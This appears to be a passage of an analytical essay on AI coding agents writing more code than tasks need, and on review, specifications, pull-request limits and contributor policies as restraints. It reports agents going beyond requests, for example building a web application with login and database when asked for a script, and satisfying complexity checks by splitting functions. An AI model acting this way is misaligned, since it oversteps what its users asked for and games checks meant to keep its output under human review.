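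Suppose a single step combines code with a fixed amount of human effort, and both have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,X^{-3} + 0.5\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of code and $Y$ is the output, both relative to their level before the agent arrived. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since $(0.25 - 1)/0.25 = -3$. If the amount of code doubles, $X^{-3}$ falls to one eighth and the output is about 1.21, a gain of 21%. Ten times as much code gives a gain of just under 26%. With unlimited code, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves

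$$Y = 0.5^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$$

so no amount of code can raise the output of this step by more than 26%.

The equal weights are only an illustration. In the model that best fitted the data, code and other work from the previous stage had a weight of 0.75, which raises the ceiling for one step to about 59%. But code goes through five such steps before release, and each step reduces the gain. In the fitted model, even unlimited code leads to only about 9% more releases after all five steps.

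Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must have helped with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same from the earlier stages, where their users changed more files and made more commits and pull requests than expected from the extra lines of code alone. An agent can, for instance, summarize a change or point out what a reviewer needs to know.

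The estimate is rough. The researchers fitted two numbers to the results for autocomplete at five stages, and they call their model highly stylised. In the model, people's effort at the later stages also stays fixed, although a team can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

The model also treats every line as useful, which is a bigger problem for judging excess. Suppose a tool triples the lines of code a developer produces, but two thirds of the result is padding. The amount of useful code hasn't changed, so the developer makes no more commits. Under the model, the lack of extra commits would reflect a lack of human effort at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues think padding is less of a concern with autocomplete, because developers accept or reject each suggestion. But people can accept code they don't need, as Fowler suspected he might have done with his playlist program.

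Faster review will get more useful code to users if that code is waiting for people to review it, but if much of the code is padding, it will mainly get the padding into the product sooner.

### More apps, but no more use

Counting releases doesn't show whether anybody uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no such change.

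The researchers then measured how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, by counting ratings on the App Store and downloads on the other two stores. Total use didn't rise in any of the three stores, and a larger share of the new apps went almost unused. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

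Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching users. They argue that if the new apps had suited people's tastes better than the old ones, more of them would have found at least a small audience.

That last step is a little too strong, because the number of apps with a small audience can grow while their share falls. If 50,000 apps appear in a month and 21% get ten ratings, 10,500 apps reach that mark. If 100,000 appear and 14% get ten ratings, 14,000 do. The App Store may therefore have gained several thousand apps a month that at least a few people cared about, and a much larger number with almost no audience.

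Total use could stay flat even if the new apps are as good as the old ones. People have limited time for their phones, and they find apps through search results and recommendations that can't feature everything. Twice as many equally good apps might then get half as much attention each. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell this explanation apart from poor quality.

The studies of agents are also going out of date quickly. The GitHub histories end in March 2026, when agents opened 17% of the site's pull requests. By September they were opening more than 40%, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

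### Inside companies

Companies often keep better records of finished work than open-source projects do. Many list each task in a tracking system such as Jira and close it once the code is in use. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed these records for 718 customers of Jellyfish, a company that sells data about engineering teams' work. Between January 2021 and March 2026, they could trace the work of about 700,000 people from the first lines of code to the closed task.

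Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that this is fair because the date of adoption depends a lot on how long legal checks, security approval and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, although a firm trying to expand quickly might also speed up its legal checks.

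In the August 2026 version of the paper, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests after adopting agents. They also closed slightly more tasks, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code but don't carry out a task themselves, had smaller effects on code and no clear effect on finished tasks.

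A firm might close the same number of tasks but make each one bigger. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. The predicted time didn't change after firms adopted AI. This makes their count of tasks more convincing than a count of releases, because releases could get bigger without their number changing.

The studies measured different groups, which helps explain the gap between 30% and 741%. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, while Demirer and colleagues measured only people who had adopted them. Engineers who already write code all day also have less room for a large percentage increase than people who occasionally contribute to GitHub projects.

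The researchers revised their paper in November 2026, with data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new results, which cover 655 firms.

| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | no clear change | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
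| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for finished tasks is higher than the 12% that the earlier version had ruled out. The added months include newer agents, which may be better at producing work that firms can use, but the set of firms also changed. Either way, more than a negligible share of the extra code now seems to end up in finished tasks, though finishing a task still takes about 19% more pull requests than before.

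### Bigger changes or worse drafts

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopt agents, reviews take longer, involve more comments and lead to more revisions. Pipeline Mag's AI-written summary, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), reports from the August version that reviewers asked for changes to 13% of pull requests before adoption, and that this share then rose by 12 percentage points.

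The size of pull requests did not change significantly, according to Pipeline Mag. The other figures support this, since 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests works out to only about 6% more lines in each, on average. Larger patches from agents therefore can't explain the 49% increase in review time.

The quality of the drafts is therefore a better explanation than their size. The amount of code could still matter in two ways. Reviewers had more pull requests to get through, so each could wait longer even if it was no bigger than before. Some of the changes reviewers requested may also have been deletions. If the researchers measured the final version of each pull request, the trimmed ones would look normal in size.

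Stricter review rules could also be responsible. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and had time to look at them about once a week. In a case like this, review would slow down even if the drafts were excellent.

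Jellyfish takes a more favourable view of the evidence. When it presented an early version of the research, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it stressed that AI was making coding faster and that quality didn't seem to suffer. It also admitted that business results hadn't caught up. Jellyfish sells software that companies use to measure what AI does for their engineers, so it benefits from their interest in the subject.

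The November version supports the point about quality, since bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had claimed days earlier that most teams approve the extra code without really looking at it, and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the paper, though he notes that bug reports don't measure outages and that firms that pay for such analysis may be more disciplined than most.

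If drafts are worse but users don't report more bugs, reviewers are probably catching the extra problems. Woodruff sees the review bottleneck as a safeguard that is working under a heavy load.

### Review as a restraint on code

So review does hold code back inside companies, but it provides only partial back-pressure, because coding sped up instead of slowing down. Woodruff cites the researchers' estimate that firms put 23% less labour into coding and 43% more into reviewing. People evidently responded to the queue by moving from coding to reviewing, while their agents kept producing more code with less human help.

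Review also comes late. Suppose a company's agent adds a login page to an internal report that nobody outside the office can open. By the time a reviewer objects, the agent has written and tested the page and the reviewer has read it. Somebody then has to remove it, and the reviewer has to check that the report still works. Review does keep the unneeded page out of the report, but asking beforehand whether the report needed one would have taken a minute.

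Companies can't easily strengthen this restraint by hiring engineers or buying AI review tools. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a newly hired engineer doesn't know it. About four in five firms had adopted AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tested such tools, concludes that the tools can't yet fully replace human reviewers.

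The researchers simulated the possible effects over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, firms' software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. These are model projections, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But Woodruff worries about how managers will react to such numbers. Managers could make review faster with smaller changes and better tests, or let more code through without anyone understanding it. Both would shorten the time to approval, so a manager who looks only at that time couldn't tell which had happened.

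Even careful reviewers may not stop much excess, because they usually receive a feature after somebody else has decided to build it. They can object to a bug or a duplicate function, but a manager who never sees the code often decides whether customers need the feature at all. An earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, offers weak evidence that AI doesn't shift attention towards that decision. It sorted about 17 million tasks by type. After firms adopted interactive coding tools, the share of engineers' tasks that AI could help with, mainly coding, rose by one percentage point from 54%. Engineers didn't use the time they saved to take on a larger share of planning and decisions. The change is tiny, though, and the analysis didn't cover autonomous agents.

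A person who builds alone, like the website owner or the consultant with the Obsidian plugin, has no such restraint. If a lone developer publishes an app, the first sign that it wasn't needed may be that nobody downloads it. That sign comes after all the work is done, and it doesn't distinguish an unneeded app from a good one that people haven't discovered yet.

Code that gets held back may still be needed. The junior engineer's changes may have been what the project needed while they waited for the weekly review. A prototype that convinces a team to drop an idea never ships, but it can save months of work. Software can also get through every stage without being worth having. Many of Microsoft's carefully planned features did, and Chen and Stratton would count them as finished work.

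## Ways to restore the restraint

Code review comes late, and people who work alone may not get any, so developers, companies and open-source projects have added restraints at other points. They run automatic checks, set the scope in advance, limit quantities, make rules for contributors, or remove code afterwards.

### Automatic checks

Most software projects already run automatic checks besides tests. A type checker finds mismatches, such as a function that needs a date but gets a list, and a linter flags suspicious or untidy code. When a check fails, the agent gets an error message within seconds or minutes and can fix the code before a person reads it.

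Some developers call this back-pressure. They argue that without automatic checks, the reviewer has to report each small mistake to the agent, so the work goes only as fast as that person can read. They have the agent run the checks after every change, not just at the end.

That spares reviewers a lot of broken code, but it does little about code that works but isn't needed. The website owner's database, login page and container set-up could pass all of these checks. An error message can even make a program longer, because the agent may respond by adding a conversion or a special case.

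Developers can also check for excess, though each check covers only one kind.

| What the check looks for | Excess it could find | Excess it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated code | A long function that the agent copied and adapted | Short copies, or the same logic written differently |
| Code that nothing uses | Most of the consultant's Obsidian plugin | A login page, because the application uses it |
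| New outside libraries | A web framework for the log totals | A web application built on Python's own web server and database |
| Patch size | A ten-file patch for a small connection | A two-line rule that skips malformed dates |

A check for unused code could have warned the consultant within days instead of after six weeks. But agents can satisfy some of these checks without removing anything unneeded. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, agents lowered their complexity scores largely by splitting functions. With a strict line limit, an agent might leave out tests or cram several steps into one line. It is therefore more useful to have a person review code that fails a size check than to reject it outright.

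### Scope set in advance

An agent receives a specification before it writes anything, so a specification can prevent a whole unneeded product. After the oversized pull request to agent-browser, nibzard proposed giving agents a "definition-of-done contract", which lists the files to change, the work to deliver and what is out of scope. The sample contract for the Steel connection allows changes to two files and rules out tests and documentation. In addition, nibzard suggested a budget of, say, three files, 100 lines or ten minutes. An agent that reaches the limit stops and reports what it has finished and what is left. Such a budget would have stopped the agent well before 454 lines, but nibzard reports no trial of either idea.

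A list of exclusions covers only what its writer thinks of. The website owner might write "no database", but she can't rule out a container set-up if she has never heard of one. She would do better to describe what she wants, such as one file she can run from the command line. That rules out the database server, the login page and the containers together.

Specifications can also introduce excess. Song's design documents went far beyond a first version, and the consultant's placeholder word "orchestrator" became a requirement. Wespiser treats the specification as binding and fixes the program's structure before coding starts. But he also has the model restate its understanding of the specification, which might have exposed the misreading of "orchestrator". The model then works in small steps, each with its own test. He tried this on a retirement simulator and found the model much more reliable,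 though it was a small project that he chose himself. The method also requires half a dozen documents, which together would probably be longer than the log script.

A plan can be much shorter than that. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent proposes a plan for the user to approve before it starts coding. Anthropic recommends skipping this for small, clear tasks, which makes sense for a one-line fix. But the website owner's request also looked small and clear, and the agent still built an application. One sentence about what it intended to build would have revealed the misunderstanding.

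### What AI companies advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary layers and flexibility that nobody requested. Its sample instructions tell the model not to guard against situations that can't happen and not to write helper functions for one-time operations. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the later model can also add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. The guide recommends telling it to mention a better approach in one sentence and then do the task as asked.

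OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may write broader tests than a small task needs. It suggests telling the model not to test minor, reversible changes when the tests would only mirror the code.

The same guides contain prompts that push models to do more. One OpenAI prompt tells the model not to settle for a partial solution to save time or tokens. Anthropic's example of a good dashboard request asks for as many relevant features as possible. Both are useful to someone who wants a complete product, but a company that applies them to every task is asking for more software than some tasks need. Pike reports that Cursor's instructions for its cloud agents push them to continue relentlessly until they strictly need the user, which leaves the user fewer chances to object.

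*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newer models. The old instructions told the model to write no comments by default and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. The new instruction tells it to write code that resembles the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss in its coding evaluations, but an evaluation that checks only whether code works wouldn't show whether the code had become longer. The new instruction also does little for the website owner, whose folder contained no code to imitate.

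Instructions have some effect. Asking models to preserve the original code made their repairs smaller in every configuration that Zhu and colleagues tested. Orlanski and colleagues found that instructions about quality made programs tidier, although most of the programs still got worse as they grew.

### Limits on quantity

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) started letting projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. A contributor who reaches the limit must close a request or get one merged before opening another. So before submitting more, the contributor learns that earlier work is still waiting, unlike the agent that kept opening 12 requests a day. Requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, set its limit at three.

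GitHub's limit on open pull requests applies to each person, so if 50 people have three open requests each, maintainers still have 150 to review. Drafts don't count toward the limit, and GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* admits that it doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source AI agent, says in the same post that the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. However, GitHub chose the testimonials and gives no figures for the effect.

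Some teams limit the size of each pull request instead. *The software industry* (2026) describes caps of around 500 lines, which turn a 6,000-line feature into twelve requests. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* argues that reviewers overlook more defects in large requests, so splitting them may well improve the review, but it doesn't remove any code. A reviewer who sees a database in the first request and a login page in the fifth may never consider whether anyone needs the application.

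A project can prevent this by approving a feature as a whole before accepting any part of it. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, has received AI-written pull requests of 1,000 lines for features its team never requested. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) quotes the project's policy, which now requires contributors to discuss significant changes with the team first.

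Size caps can also discourage useful work. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a senior developer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, submitted a large feature he had written with Claude Code. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) gives its size as roughly 9,200 lines of code, 11,200 of tests and 1,300 of documentation. A cap on total lines would have given Collina a reason to leave out the tests. Counting only code removes that problem, but a harmless reorganisation can still exceed the limit, since moving a 300-line function to another file deletes 300 lines and adds 300.

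InfoQ (2026) reports that two software companies, Rootly and Rewind, now judge pull requests by the damage they could do rather than by their length. That makes sense for deciding how carefully to review a change, but it doesn't show whether the change adds more than the task needs, because an unnecessary feature can be safe.

Spending limits take even less account of need. Anthropic's tools let developers cap the cost of a run and the number of additional agents an agent can start. If the agent reaches its spending limit halfway through building the web application, the website owner will have neither an application nor a script. A cap works better if the agent first delivers the smallest useful version, since stopping it after that does less harm.

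### Rules for contributors

Requiring contributors to read and test their own submissions restores some of the effort that agents removed. Someone who has to read 454 lines before sending them has a reason to want fewer. In *Anti-patterns*, Willison argues that people who skip this step are delegating the actual work to the reviewer. He recommends small pull requests with evidence of testing, such as notes or screenshots.

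Projects have adopted many such rules. Hora and colleagues found 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly among GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects. About 83% of these policies permit or encourage AI-assisted code, and 15% forbid it. 67% require a high level of human involvement. Few of the rules the researchers quote are about excess, but Apache Flink, a system for processing data, rejects padded commit messages and "tests that do not exercise the change". The researchers didn't measure whether the policies work, and they warn that strict rules may put off legitimate contributors.

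OpenAI restricted contributions to its coding agent, Codex, in January 2026. According to Shigeoka, the maintainers now close uninvited pull requests without review, because outsiders don't know the design or the near-term plans. Some contributors filed feature requests instead, with sample code in their own copies of the project. These contributors still write the code, but the maintainers can now reject an idea without reviewing its code.

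The game engine project Godot (2026) announced a policy that limits scope more directly, by requiring anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before submitting a new feature or a significant reorganisation. Godot also forbids using AI to write substantial pieces of code. Its maintainers say that reviewing is rewarding when it teaches a future maintainer, but demoralising when their feedback goes to a machine.

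Curl's experience suggests that rules that rely on honesty may not last. LWN reports that Stenberg added a question about AI use to curl's form for security reports. People answered truthfully for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the worthless reports had gone, but the project was getting more reports overall, and better ones. Ending the payments may have driven away the worst reports, but the project also changed where people submit them, and AI models were improving at the same time.

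Maintainers can cause some of the excess themselves. Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing tool tldraw, used Claude Code to write up small anomalies as issues. Shigeoka describes how outsiders then gave those issues to their own agents and sent back patches that passed the automatic checks but ignored the project's design. In January 2026 tldraw began closing outside pull requests automatically, but this deals with patches only after they arrive. Ruiz could have avoided some of them by checking that each issue was worth fixing before he published it.

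Restrictions can also keep out people whose work a project needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 294 projects by Baltes and colleagues, who found that the merge rate for one-time contributors' requests was 18% lower than they would have expected without AI-generated contributions. That drop may reflect worse submissions as well as more suspicious reviewers. AI is also not always the only reason for a restriction. The Ladybird web browser project stopped accepting outside code in June 2026, partly for fear that attackers might earn its maintainers' trust and then abuse it.

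### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can comment before a human reviewer is free. In spring 2025, Jellyfish turned on Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, for 18 of its own engineers and compared the 43 working days before with the 43 after. The average engineer opened 23.9 pull requests in the second period, up from 11.4. Human reviewers requested changes to 3.0% of them, down from 4.9%, and bugs per engineer fell from 2.7 to 2.2.

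These results are weaker than they look. There was no comparison group in those months, so a better coding agent or different work could also have raised the number of pull requests. The fall in change requests is a percentage of a larger number:

$$18 \times 11.4 \times 0.049 \approx 10 \qquad 18 \times 23.9 \times 0.030 \approx 13$$

Reviewers requested changes to about 10 pull requests before the trial and 13 during it. Splitting the same work into smaller pull requests would lower the percentage that needed changes even if the code were no better.

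Jellyfish also reports that the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268, but the trial may not have shown any drop in size. The same two numbers appear in a comparison from early 2026, as the averages for 54 engineers who didn't use Bugbot and 18 colleagues who did. It is very unlikely that both comparisons produced exactly the same averages. If the drop were real, each engineer would have changed 62% fewer lines in total, which might mean that Bugbot had removed a lot of excess.

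In the 2026 comparison, Bugbot users' pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, while their colleagues' took 5.5 hours. Jellyfish thinks the requests took longer because more of them were competing for human reviewers' attention. If so, the AI reviewer sped up the first comments without easing the later bottleneck in human review. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in results like these, but it did publish the longer times.

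An AI reviewer may also tend to favor extra code, as the model that wrote the patch did. The model that reviewed the consultant's plugin praised its growing scope, and in Goel and colleagues' study, models that audited patches left nearly two thirds of the unneeded code in place. A reviewer that looks for missing checks can make the program longer. Using another company's model might help, but many models add too much code by default. It is probably more useful to give the reviewer the original request and ask what could be removed from the patch.

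### Removal

Removing code is the only restraint that still works after everyone has approved a mistake. A team can make removal more likely by giving each new feature an owner and an expiry date. When that date arrives, the team deletes the feature unless someone argues for keeping it.

Suppose the company from the earlier example builds its 200-line feature with an agent and finds after a year that nobody uses it. Upkeep costs $200 a year, so deleting the feature saves $400 over the remaining two years. Deletion is worthwhile if checking that nothing depends on the feature and removing it costs less than $400 in total. An agent can help search for uses of the code and run the tests.

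However, use is an imperfect guide to whether code is needed. Code that restores a backup may be essential even if it doesn't run for years. A rule that deletes anything unused for 90 days would remove a report that the company needs every December. Agents that tidy code can also change what it does. When Goel and colleagues pruned patches automatically, about one in nine stopped working.

Anthropic suggests asking Claude to delete its temporary files when it finishes. This is sensible, but it would not remove most of the unneeded code in Goel and colleagues' patches, which was part of the fix itself. Prototypes are safer in a separate folder with a deletion date, as long as no other program uses anything in it. If one does, somebody has to maintain that code.

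### The website owner's request

The website owner has no colleagues and no review queue, so many of these restraints would have done nothing for her.

| Restraint | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| Type checker, linter and tests | The finished web application passes |
| Ban on new outside libraries | The agent probably can't use its usual web framework |
| "One file that I can run from the command line" | The agent writes a script |
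| Plan to approve | She can object before the agent writes any code |
| Limit of 100 lines | The agent stops early and has to explain why it needs more |
| Limit on open pull requests | No effect, because she has none |
| Spending limit | The agent may stop with the application half built |
| Rule to test before submitting | She checks the totals, which are correct |
| Removal | She replaces the application after the agent has built it |

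Adding the sentence about one file is the simplest solution, but she would have to know that she needed it. The agent could instead ask whether she wants a script or a website. OpenAI says in a guide that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result. The guide also offers developers prompts that make the model finish the authorised work before asking clarifying questions. For a request like hers, it would be more useful to ask before any work starts.

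None of this would stop the script from silently skipping log entries with malformed dates, because the code that skips them fits in one file and adds only a couple of lines. She could catch the problem by asking the agent to make the script print how many entries it skipped, which would make the script slightly longer.
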